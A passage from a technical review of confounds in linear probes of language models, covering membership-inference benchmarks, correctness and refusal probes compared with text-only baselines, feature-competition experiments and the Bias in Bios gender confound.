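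Das and colleagues conclude that these evaluations do not show whether models leak their training data. A blind classifier's higher score doesn't by itself show that the attacks used the same cues, because the classifier learns from labelled members and non-members, while most attacks compute a fixed score from the model's predictions. Other results give more specific reasons to suspect that they did. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) cites a comparison in which one well-known attack scored about 0.7 on WikiMIA but about 0.5 when members and non-members came from a random split of Wikipedia pages. Maricato also tested whether a model's output adds anything to a blind classifier, which is the logic of conditional probing. On data from a random split, the strongest signal from sampled continuations raised AUROC by only 0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to 0.024.

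WikiMIA remains in use. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) presents a new attack and evaluates it there, alongside two other benchmarks.

### An activation probe with and without the date gap

In *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a model's activations to detect whether a text was in its training data. They collected texts that the target model had not seen, labelled a random half of them "members", and fine-tuned a copy of the model on that half. They then trained a linear probe to separate the two halves using the copy's activations, and applied it to the original model. The probe reads the activations at the last token of a template that presents the text and asks whether it is correct.

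Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, ran a bag-of-words classifier on the two date-split benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, WikiMIA and ArxivMIA. Liu and colleagues had built ArxivMIA from older paper abstracts and abstracts published from 2024 on. The other two test sets in the table come from a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had deliberately added benchmark questions to its training data.

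| Test set | Text only (AUROC) | Best other attack | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, Pythia 2.8B | 0.988 | 0.655 | 0.698 |
| ArxivMIA, OpenLLaMA 13B | 0.596 | 0.559 | 0.603 |
| PubMedQA, added once | not reported | 0.530 | 0.540 |
| CommonsenseQA, added twice | not reported | 0.500 | 0.519 |

In the last two rows, members and non-members come from the same benchmark and no date separates them. With about 800 test items per class, an AUROC at chance level has a standard error of 0.014, so 0.540 is probably a weak but real signal, and 0.519 could easily be chance.

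Liu and colleagues assigned the labels in the probe's training data at random, so an audit of that data would have found nothing wrong. The date gap was in the test data and in the validation data they used to choose the layer and the learning rate. The gap can still raise the probe's score. Fine-tuning makes the "member" half more familiar to the model, so the probe may learn to detect familiarity in general, and text about events before 2017 is familiar to Pythia whether or not a particular page was in its training data.

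The drop from 0.698 to 0.540 and 0.519 doesn't measure the effect of dates alone, because the models and subjects also differ. Wikipedia text probably occurs in training data many times, while the added questions occurred once or twice, and Liu and colleagues attribute the weak scores to this low exposure. They also drew their non-members from the standard version of each benchmark and don't mention excluding the added questions. Any that were included would have moved the scores toward 0.5. But Braun considers the weak scores the most informative published result on activation probes for membership, because it is the only one where members and non-members come from the same pool.

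Liu and colleagues submitted their paper, with both the strong and weak results, on June 3, 2024. Das and colleagues submitted theirs on June 23, and Meeus and colleagues' classifier dates from the same week. The blind baselines are therefore retrospective evidence, and weaker than usual because they test the benchmark on which the probe did well, not the data used to train it. They show why 0.698 did not prove success. Meeus and colleagues credit Duan and colleagues with raising the problem first. Earlier in 2024, Duan and colleagues had found that attacks scored higher as the time gap between the groups grew. Their warning probably came before the probe's results, but it concerned attacks based on a model's predictions and gave no score for the probe's data.

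### Braun's correction for surface differences

Braun wanted to keep the probe and correct its score. The audit compares a suspect set, such as a published benchmark, with a reference set that the model has not seen. The two sets must first be exchangeable, which means that the text alone must not reveal an item's set. Braun lists three ways to achieve this:

- **Random injection.** Someone splits a pool of items at random before training and adds only one half to the training data. This is the only exact method.
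- **A commissioned twin.** Writers produce new items to match the old ones. GSM1k, for example, imitates the maths benchmark GSM8K in difficulty, number of steps and size of the answers.
- **A held-out split.** The training corpus comes with a test portion drawn from the same distribution.

Splitting by date or by website doesn't produce exchangeable sets of member and non-member text, and most benchmarks have no exchangeable held-out counterpart. The probe must also read only the text before the answer. Contamination makes a model better at answering, so a probe that reads the answer could detect this improvement instead of memory of the question.

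Even well-matched sets may differ slightly, so Braun adds a correction. A surface difference in vocabulary should already be visible in the averaged token embeddings, whereas a trace of memory should appear only at later layers. Braun therefore tests how accuracy changes with depth, not how high it is. If $a_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ and the weights $w_\ell$ rise with depth and sum to zero, then subtracting any constant baseline $b$ has no effect:

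$$\sum_\ell w_\ell(a_\ell-b)=\sum_\ell w_\ell a_\ell-b\sum_\ell w_\ell=\sum_\ell w_\ell a_\ell.$$

This solves the problem that made Braun's earlier margins depend on the number of baseline features. Another problem remains, because surface differences can also become easier or harder to read at deeper layers. In one simulation without contamination, a surface signal that grew by half from the first layer to the last triggered the test 71.7% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

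The placebo baseline is meant to capture this change. Braun compares the suspect set with half of the reference set, sorts the other half by a surface feature, and forms two placebo groups from its extremes. Braun adjusts the split until a probe on the embeddings separates the placebo groups about as well as it separates the real sets. Neither placebo group was in the training data, so any change in accuracy with depth must come from surface differences. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% at the embeddings to 70% at a late layer for the real sets, and from 60% to 68% for the placebo groups. Then only the remaining 2 points could be a sign of memory.

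On WikiMIA, a blind classifier, one without access to the model, was about 86% accurate, so the protocol gave no verdict. The placebo accounted for only 25% to 28% of the apparent signal on two small Pythia models. The rest might be real membership or a surface difference that the placebo groups didn't share, and there is no way to tell which from the data. On four audits with training and held-out text from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, the blind classifier was 49% to 52% accurate and the probe detected no sign of membership.

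### A correction noisier than the test

Braun's cleanest data came from the same project as Liu and colleagues' contaminated model. The project's developers had added a random part of the PIQA benchmark to the training data, 7 or 50 times, and the withheld part served as the reference set. Classifiers that never saw the model were 51% to 52% accurate. The p-values come from a permutation test that refits the probe after each shuffle of the labels.

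| Copies in training | Text given to the probe | Corrected signal | p, placebo held fixed | Spread of placebo relative to shuffled results | p, placebo allowed to vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.0035 | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.0049 | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0108 | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | −0.0046 | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |

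The third row looks like a detection, and it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests, which requires p below 0.0125. But it is odd that 7 copies would leave a clearer trace than 50, and the same items gave a negative result when the probe read only the question. That audit also showed nothing significant until Braun subtracted the placebo baseline.

The placebo baseline is an estimate from a limited set of texts, with a random split and a search for the right degree of separation, so treating it as a known number was a mistake. Shuffling the labels changed the main comparison but not the placebo, so the shuffled results did not include the placebo's uncertainty. When Braun recomputed the placebo with eight random seeds, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled results.

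If the two errors are independent, their variances add. For the third row, the true spread is

$$\sqrt{1+1.31^2}\approx1.65$$

times what the test had assumed. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result 2.43 standard deviations above zero. Dividing by 1.65 leaves 1.47 standard deviations, or a p-value of about 0.07. Braun's own calculation, which added random noise of the measured size to the shuffled results, gave 0.0745.

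Part of the noise was to be expected, because the placebo probe trains on about as many texts as the main probe and is no more precise. Braun attributes much of the rest to the surface feature used for sorting. That feature closely tracked the relevant differences between items in the simulations, but with real text it is a rough guess. If it is nearly unrelated to those differences, the split is close to arbitrary. Weakening the feature in simulation increased the placebo's standard deviation about twentyfold.

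Averaging the placebo over many splits would reduce the noise from any single split, but not the error that all splits share because they draw on the same texts. The widened test is approximate, since some reference items influence both the main comparison and the placebo. Braun therefore treats results near the threshold as unresolved. The four null results don't show that activations carry no trace of membership, because in simulation the method needed an accuracy difference of roughly one to two percentage points to detect an effect 80% of the time.

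### Subtracting a baseline or rebuilding the data

Subtracting an estimated baseline removes bias but adds variance, so it helps only when the bias is larger than the noise. In the PIQA data, random assignment had already removed the bias, and the correction produced little except a false lead. In WikiMIA, the bias was large, but the correction could remove only the part that its sorting feature captured. An auditor who subtracts a baseline should recompute it on fresh splits and include its spread in the error bars. The same applies to a probe's margin over a text classifier, which is also a difference between two estimates.

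Rebuilding the data avoids the subtraction if texts are randomly assigned to be members or non-members and nobody filters one group afterwards. Meeus and colleagues found that a bag-of-words classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on seven parts of the Pile's official random split. However, many held-out texts in that split closely resemble training texts, which blurs the distinction between members and non-members. The MIMIR benchmark therefore drops held-out texts that share too many word sequences with the training data. Because this filter applies only to non-members, they end up more unusual than the members. With MIMIR's strict filter, the bag-of-words score rose to 0.78 for medical papers and 0.86 for computer code.

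*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids one-sided filtering by splitting texts according to when they appear in training. It uses a Pythia checkpoint from partway through the first pass over the shuffled data. Texts the model had already trained on are members and later texts are non-members, and both went through the same filters. Blind classifiers scored 0.49 to 0.505. Six published attacks on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters scored 0.487 to 0.513, none significantly above chance.

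Where no random split exists, researchers can match members to non-members. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) filtered non-members strictly, then searched the training data for members with similar word frequencies, dates and quality. The bag-of-words score averaged 0.50 over nine kinds of text, while the best attack averaged 0.68 and did better on data such as curated maths problems than on ordinary pre-training text. Deliberately mismatching the members changed some attacks' scores by as much as 0.42. The bag-of-words baseline is less reassuring here than after random assignment, because the search had minimized differences in word frequency, which is what a bag-of-words classifier measures. An independent check would use features not used in the matching, such as phrases, punctuation or sentence structure.

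Researchers can randomly assign any property that they can impose on a text or a model, such as which documents a model trains on or which facts it learns to conceal. They can't randomly assign harmfulness or truth to a fixed sentence, so rebuilding a dataset for those concepts means writing matched examples. Researchers still need a text baseline to find the differences that the matching missed.

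## Probes for correctness and refusal, scored against question text

Researchers also train probes to predict, before a model writes anything, whether it will answer a question correctly, answer it incorrectly or refuse. These probes usually use the activation at the last token of the prompt. Developers could use a reliable probe to send hard questions to a stronger model. The labels come from the model's own answers, so a probe that predicts them well may seem to detect whether the model has the knowledge needed to answer.

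Question text alone can often predict correctness and refusal labels. A model's training data doesn't cover events after its cutoff, so a question that mentions 2025 will probably lead to an error or a refusal. Models also fail more often on questions about little-known people than on questions about famous ones. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes further cues. Models do better in some domains than in others, and a guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time. Incomplete answer keys also cause some correct answers to be marked wrong, for example when the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field.

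Seo and colleagues measured these cues together by training a classifier on the output of sBERT, a small sentence encoder, to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier had no access to Llama's activations, but its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

### Separating recency from error

If a benchmark combines easy questions about the past with questions about recent events, "correct" and "old" become nearly the same label. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, therefore added obscure older questions, such as who won the best actor award at the 1968 Oscars. The resulting benchmark, ConfabQA, has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the 143 well-known questions, 33% of the 153 obscure ones and 20% of the 488 about events after the training cutoff, so an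 old question no longer implied a correct answer.

The design did not work for Llama 3.2 3B, which answered 81% of the older questions correctly but only one of the 488 recent ones. Labelling every older question "correct" and every recent one "incorrect" would be right 92.6% of the time.

Kazei compared the probes with four logistic regressions that had no access to activations:

- TF-IDF scores for words and word pairs
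- numeric features such as length, number of capitalized words and the year mentioned
- the numeric features plus the question's domain
- the numeric features, the domain and the category (well known, obscure or recent)

The last baseline is deliberately strict because the category includes a person's estimate of difficulty. The table gives Qwen's text-baseline margins, which compare the probe at its best layer with the best of the four baselines.

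| What the probe predicts | Majority class (%) | Best baseline (%) | Probe (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, older questions | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure questions | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, recent questions | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |

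On the older questions, the correctness probe beat the majority class by 32 points, but the baselines could account for 29 of those points. The refusal probe had a clearer advantage, which was even larger for Gemma 2 2B (+16.3) but only +2.2 for Llama. Llama refused 475 of the 487 recent questions it failed to answer, so the year nearly determined the label and the best baseline reached 93.6%.

The refusal probe may mostly predict the model's next word. When Kazei passed the probe's direction through Qwen's output layer, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", the word that opens most of Qwen's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff"). The model's own next-token probabilities would be another useful baseline.

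The contrast between refusal and correctness also depends on the grader. In the main analysis, Qwen graded its own answers. After a stricter grader with web search relabelled them, the refusal probe's margin over TF-IDF fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while the correctness probe's rose from 6.0 to 9.8.

### Margins on other question sets

Kazei also used TriviaQA and PopQA, which is built from Wikidata entries. In one experiment, Kazei fitted new probes and text baselines on each set, using samples with equal class sizes. In another, Kazei fitted a correctness probe on one of the three sets and applied it unchanged to the other two. The table compares the results with the original ConfabQA margins.

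| Target and model | Over text, ConfabQA | Over text, new probes on PopQA / TriviaQA | Over majority class, unchanged probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, Qwen3-1.7B | +2.4 | +4.4 / +9.6 | −1.2 |
| Correctness, Gemma 2 2B | +1.7 | not run | −7.0 |
| Correctness, Llama 3.2 3B | +2.4 | +24.9 / +21.3 | +15.2 |
| Refusal, Qwen3-1.7B | +7.4 | +10.2 / +16.0 | not run |
| Refusal, Gemma 2 2B | +16.3 | not run | not run |
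| Refusal, Llama 3.2 3B | +2.2 | +18.4 / +25.4 | not run |

The ConfabQA margin did not predict how well correctness probes transferred. The three models' margins were within a point of each other, but only Llama's probe transferred well. Within each question set, it beat the majority class by an average of 18.9 points, and it kept about 81% of that advantage on the other sets. Gemma's average advantage fell from +13.1 points to −7.0 on the other sets, and Qwen's fell from +8.7 to −1.2. These figures are measured against the majority class, so they don't show how much better Llama's probe transferred than a text classifier would.

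Recency helps explain why ConfabQA understated Llama's signal. The best correctness baseline scored 91.8%, so no probe could beat it by a margin of more than 8.2 points. On balanced samples of only the older questions, Llama's margin was +11.4 points, compared with +1.3 for Qwen and +2.5 for Gemma. Llama was also the model whose probe transferred, but it had only 57 questions per class, and its margin was consistent with zero when individual questions were resampled.

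Refusal had no transfer test because Qwen and Gemma rarely refused questions from the other sets. The newly fitted probes show only whether a large margin on one set goes with a large margin on another. Llama had its smallest margin on ConfabQA and large margins on the other sets, where the year no longer revealed the label. Qwen's margins on the other sets are based on 39 and 28 refusals, and their ranges over repeated samples include zero.

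Llama's successful transfer may be partly due to refusals. On ConfabQA, it gave about 44 wrong answers and otherwise refused or answered correctly. A probe that detected only refusals would therefore score about 94.4% for correctness. Probes trained on PopQA and TriviaQA scored 94.0% and 93.8% on ConfabQA. By the same calculation, a probe that detected only refusals would score about 78% on TriviaQA, well above the majority class at 54%. When Kazei removed refusals and fitted new probes, Llama's margins were still +20.8 on PopQA and +17.7 on TriviaQA. Llama's activations therefore distinguish correct from wrong answers, but the new probes' results don't show that the transferred probes used that distinction.

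Gemma's collapse may be partly due to a shifted cut-off. Its ConfabQA probe was right on 38.3% of PopQA questions, whereas always predicting "incorrect" would have been right on 80.2%, so the probe must have labelled more than half of the questions Gemma got wrong as "correct". The probe standardized the PopQA activations using averages from its training set, so a general shift in activations between the datasets could have caused these errors even if the probe still ranked the questions well.

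In a second comparison, Seo and colleagues split three datasets so that training and test questions came from different domains, and also removed yes-or-no questions from Mintaka. Their probe was a small neural network rather than a linear classifier. Each cell gives AUROC on the original split, then on the split by domain.

| Dataset | Question text alone | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 → 0.576 | 0.888 → 0.703 | 0.062 → 0.128 |
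| Mintaka | 0.667 → 0.616 | 0.771 → 0.728 | 0.104 → 0.112 |
| Explain | 0.694 → 0.619 | 0.847 → 0.686 | 0.153 → 0.067 |

The datasets with larger original margins had smaller margins on new domains. The text classifier's score was a better guide to how well the probe would transfer. The probe's score fell most on ParaRel, where question text was most predictive, and least on Mintaka, where it was least predictive. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the comparison shows why an auditor should report the text classifier's score as well as the margin.

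Correctness probes sometimes transfer to other datasets. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on general trivia questions for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other knowledge datasets and outperformed baselines that had no access to activations.

### The best of 29 layers

Kazei's margins compare the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, especially when there are more scores. If every layer and baseline had a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, each accuracy measured on 784 questions would have a standard error of 1.4 points. On average, the best of 29 would be about 2 standard errors too high and the best of four about 1, which would give the probe a margin of 1.4 points without any real advantage. With only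 the 153 obscure questions, this false margin would be about 3.2 points.

Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real effect is smaller. Kazei estimated it by shuffling the labels and repeating the search over layers. The shuffles gave an average margin over TF-IDF of +0.6 points, and 5% of them gave more than about +1.3. Llama's correctness margin of +0.9 on balanced ConfabQA samples is therefore not evidence of a signal. The estimate is a rough guide for the other margins, because shuffling also stops the text from predicting the label.

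The size of the bias varies. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on separate validation data instead of test data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports negligible bias for correctness probes, but it compared choosing the number of dimensions with fixing it at eight, so its result is only weak evidence about choosing a layer.

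The most direct correction is nested cross-validation:

1. Set aside one fold of questions for testing.
2. Use cross-validation within the remaining questions to choose the probe's layer and settings, and also to choose the baseline.
3. Refit both on all the remaining questions and score them once on the test fold.
4. Repeat for each fold and calculate the margin from the paired results.

The search over layers is part of the tuning that a permutation test repeats after each shuffle of the labels, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) does for 29 layers. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) tested the alternative of choosing a model first and then shuffling the labels for that model alone. With eight candidate models and no real effect, this gave a false positive 24% of the time. Repeating the search after each shuffle reduced the rate to 4%.

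These permutation tests measure whether a probe beats chance. To test whether the probe beats a text baseline, one can resample the test questions and recalculate the difference between their scores. Related questions need to be grouped here too. Kazei did not group ConfabQA's templated questions, even in cross-validation, and this omission may have helped the text baselines as much as the probes.

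### Probes that beat the words

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict a model's success on maths and coding problems before it began to answer. They chose layers on validation data and used the test set once. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.64 for TF-IDF and 0.61 for length. But length scored higher than the linear probe for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.73 to 0.68), and TF-IDF scored slightly higher than the probe for a distilled DeepSeek model on code. The maths scores are averages over three benchmarks, one of which has only 30 test questions, so small differences mean little. The study did not test transfer between maths and code.

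A text baseline may also be too weak. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe for a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems beat TF-IDF by 0.11 AUROC, but beat a baseline using the entropy of the model's predictions by only 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). *Masked by Consensus* (2026) proposes a probe on a different model as the baseline for correctness probes.

A probe adds little when other cues already predict the label well. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured the gain from adding activations to output-based features, much as conditional probing does. In one task, the item's identity alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, and activations added only 0.002. In a multiple-choice task, where the probe alone was weaker, activations added 0.029.

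Once a model has begun to reason, the text baseline should include that reasoning too. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that probes for a model's decision to intervene beat TF-IDF modestly before reasoning and substantially afterwards. However, its text classifier was given only the prompt, so the larger advantage after reasoning could come from words in the reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared different answers to the same question, which holds domain, year and popularity constant. In one such comparison, the probe scored 0.655 and a text classifier 0.611, and the difference could be due to chance.

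A more demanding test uses wording that points to the wrong label. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world. They also wrote 220 misleading requests. One asks how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock". The wording suggests that the request needs live data, but the request itself gives the number. The table gives the percentage of requests for which all three predictions were correct.

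| Classifier | Main test (%) | Misleading requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8 | 58.2–62.3 |
| Word, character and sentence-embedding baselines | 83.3–86.0 | 35.9–38.6 |

The probes' margins over the best baseline grew from 7–9 points to 20–24, so the ordinary test had understated their advantage. The probes' scores still fell by more than 30 points, which suggests that they used some of the same cues as the baselines, although the misleading requests may also be harder. Choo and colleagues kept only requests that passed another language model's checks, which could favour probes on language models over simpler classifiers.

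A probe can score well on average yet add nothing in one category. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, labelled passages of models' written reasoning with eight operations, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. Across three models, the probes' average AUROC was 0.895 to 0.937, compared with 0.802 to 0.854 for the best word-based classifier. The exception was decomposition (splitting a problem into smaller ones). The wording of this step is so formulaic that the word-based classifier did slightly better on average precision, a measure that penalizes false alarms.

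Decomposition transferred well despite its lack of a margin. When Jeong and colleagues applied the Qwen3-8B probes unchanged to reasoning about two other benchmarks, decomposition had AUROCs of 0.951 and 0.970, above the eight-category averages of 0.938 and 0.948. This is probably because the model uses the same stock phrases for any problem. Testing the probe on reasoning written by another model, or with those phrases reworded, would show whether it depends on them.

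## Experiments with known confounds: which feature a probe follows

Text baselines and metadata checks can show that a confound is available, but not whether a probe will use it. To study that choice, researchers build training data in which two features always agree, then test the classifier on examples where they disagree. For example, one class might contain Spanish passages with computer code and the other English passages without it:

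| | Contains code | No code |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, class X | Test |
| English | Test | Training, class Y |

Language and the presence of code are perfectly confounded in the training data but not in the test examples. Given Spanish text without code, a classifier will answer X if it follows language and Y if it follows code.

### Measuring feature strength

In experiments posted on an online forum, researchers ran this test on 663 pairs of features drawn from a set of 37. The features included language, hedging, emotional tone, harmfulness, lying, and a random string inserted once. They trained linear probes on Qwen3-1.7B's activations, averaged over each passage, and also fine-tuned copies of the whole model.

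Let $\ell$ be the classifier's average log-odds for class X, whose training examples have both features. The result of a contest between features $A$ and $B$ is

$$D_{AB}=\tfrac12\left[\ell(A\text{ without }B)-\ell(B\text{ without }A)\right].$$

The score is positive if the classifier follows $A$. If the log-odds were 6 for Spanish without code and −4 for English with code, the score would be half the difference, or 5, and the classifier would favor language over code by odds of about 150 to 1.

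The researchers then used least squares to give each feature a strength $s$ so that $D_{AB}\approx s_A-s_B$ across all pairs. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game.

To test the strengths, the researchers left out one pair at a time and predicted its result from the others. For probes, the predictions explained 85% of the variance and were right about the winner 96.5% of the time. For fine-tuned models, the figures were 74% and 92.4%. The features in each left-out pair had already competed against others, so these results don't show that the strength of a new feature can be predicted. A predictor based on word counts scored about 0.67 at picking the winner, and one based on length scored 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5.

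Language and leetspeak (replacing letters with digits) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest, which is a problem for safety probes. The evidence is preliminary because an AI system carried out most of the work and the researchers did not review its code in detail. They thought at least one of their conclusions was probably wrong, but were about 80% confident in the overall picture.

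### Why the larger activation difference wins

For probes, strength closely tracked the mean activation difference, which is how far a feature shifts the average activation. A simple model explains why. Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the shifts that the two features cause, and suppose that they add. The averages of the two training classes then differ by $v_A+v_B$, and a strongly regularized probe points roughly in that direction. A test example with $A$ but not $B$ lies, on average, $\frac12(v_A-v_B)$ from the midpoint between the classes, so its score is

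$$(v_A+v_B)\cdot\tfrac12(v_A-v_B)=\tfrac12\left(\lVert v_A\rVert^2-\lVert v_B\rVert^2\right).$$

When two features conflict, the probe follows the one that differs more between the classes. In the copper dataset, the classes differ by 4 standard deviations in length and 1 in truth, so the probe favors length by a log-odds of $\frac12(16-1)=7.5$, or odds of about 1,800 to 1.

An auditor can't calculate each of the two shifts from aliased training data, which determines only their sum. A small extra set of texts in which the features vary separately would be enough for a rough comparison.

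Making the target concept more blatant in the text rarely stops a probe from following a confound. When the researchers intensified the losing feature, for instance by making every sentence an outrageous lie, the probes' log-odds moved toward it by only 0.22 on average, and the winner changed in one of 663 contests.

### Why fine-tuned models follow different features

The ranking of features for probes was almost identical in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. Its correlation with the ranking for fine-tuned versions of the same model was only 0.63. These two rankings differed most for safety concepts and planted triggers such as the random string.

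A string that occurs once barely changes an average over a whole passage, but a fine-tuned model can learn to detect it. The choice of token therefore explains part of the disagreement. Activation differences at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, correlated with fine-tuning strength at 0.85, compared with 0.63 for differences averaged over the passage. The researchers could not fully explain the rest of the disagreement.

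Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved fine-tuned models toward that feature but had little effect on the averaged probes. A fine-tuned classifier's use of a shortcut, such as BERT's reliance on word overlap, is therefore weak evidence about what a probe trained on the same data will use.

### Relative extractability

In an earlier study, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured how easily a model can learn each feature separately. The target feature always determined the label, and the spurious feature usually accompanied it. They varied the share of training examples that had the spurious feature without the target feature, which serve as counterexamples to the shortcut.

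Their measure is minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the texts. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. Before each block, a classifier trains on the labels already sent, and its predictions determine how many bits the next ones cost:

$$\text{MDL}=-\sum_k\sum_{i\in\text{block }k}\log_2 p_{k-1}(y_i\mid x_i).$$

An easily detected feature has a low MDL because the classifier soon predicts its labels confidently. Relative extractability is the spurious feature's MDL divided by the target's, so a value above 1 means the target is easier to extract.

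In a test with sequences of numbers, the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, relative extractability was about 1.3, and a small network learned the target perfectly when 0.1% of the training data were counterexamples. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, relative extractability was about 0.001, and the network failed even with a large share of counterexamples.

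Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to recognize grammatical sentences, using 20 pairings of a grammatical rule with a confound such as sentence length. For each pairing, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples that gave nearly perfect performance. Models tended to need fewer counterexamples when the target was easier to extract relative to the confound. The rank correlation between this share and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the target was easier to extract than the confound, the models learned it even without counterexamples. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found the same tendency when they trained GPT-2 with rewards instead of labels.

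As Lovering and colleagues acknowledge, these correlations don't show that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They also come from fine-tuning, so a probe may rank the features differently.

### Gender and profession in Bias in Bios

The *Bias in Bios* dataset (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) allows a similar test with a naturally occurring confound. It contains 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, many of which have far more men than women or the reverse. Researchers can strengthen the association between gender and occupation by selecting which biographies to include.

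Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trained linear classifiers on frozen activations from DistilBERT, a small language model, to distinguish pairs of professions in biographies. They selected the biographies so that a person's gender usually matched the one typical of their profession in the training set but never in the test set. Accuracy averaged 28.3% for the five most similar pairs, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58.4% for the five most different, such as rapper and nurse. This fits the idea that a probe relies more on a confound when the target is hard to extract, although accuracies in the two groups overlapped. The researchers also made a quarter of the training labels wrong, which increased reliance on shortcuts in their other experiments.

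*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) tested an extreme case in which every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. A linear classifier trained on averaged activations from Pythia-70M was 61.9% accurate overall on a balanced test set, and 24.4% accurate in the worst of the four gender-profession groups.

Their method, SHIFT, edits the model's internal features. They found 67 sparse-autoencoder features that contributed to the classifier's predictions, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* tests a simpler alternative, which is to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and train a new probe on the same men and women.

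| Method | Layer probed | Accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 4 | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| Remove 10 features at the embeddings | 4 | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Remove the other 45 features | 4 | 84 | 58.5 |
| Remove all 55 features | 4 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Remove all 55 and retrain | 4 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Delete gendered words | 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Delete gendered words | 4 | 86.5 | not reported |
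| Train on balanced data | 4 | 93.0 | 91.9 |

The 89.2% accuracy for word deletion almost equals SHIFT's best result, but the word-deletion probe used an earlier layer, layer 1. Without a score for an ordinary probe at that layer, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing layers. At layer 4, deletion raised accuracy from 61.9% to 86.5%, so gendered words clearly caused much of the original failure. The 10 features at the embeddings, which can reflect only individual tokens, also helped more than the other 45 combined.

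Bias in Bios is therefore an easy test for methods that edit features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a 12.5% increase in worst-group accuracy from more specialized autoencoders, and the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) matches or exceeds SHIFT with less computation. Neither result on this dataset shows that feature editing would work on a confound that is not tied to particular words.

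### Deleting words as a diagnostic

An auditor who suspects that certain words are a confound can delete them from the training texts, retrain the probe, and compare the two probes on examples where those words predict the wrong label. If the retrained probe is much more accurate, this suggests that the first probe used those words.

If no such examples exist, the auditor can swap the words. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and replaced the pronouns and titles with those of the other gender. This changed between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predicted occupations, depending on the classifier.

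Deletion can leave much of a confound in place. After De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles, a bag-of-words classifier still predicted gender with 65.5% accuracy and a neural network with 68.2%, on data with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. Words such as "husband" and "mother" still indicated gender, and too many words were correlated with gender to delete them all.

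A classifier trained on edited text may also respond to the deleted words if they appear in the test text. The neural network trained without "she" gave the word a high attention weight in test biographies, probably because the pretrained embedding of "she" resembles those of words that remained in training. The final test should therefore include unedited text.

### Finding dataset faults through a trained probe

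An auditor has to suspect a particular cue before testing it by deletion or swapping. Marks and colleagues argue that SHIFT doesn't require this, because a person inspecting the features may notice an unexpected cue. Their experiment doesn't test this claim well, since the researchers who judged the features had chosen gender as the confound.

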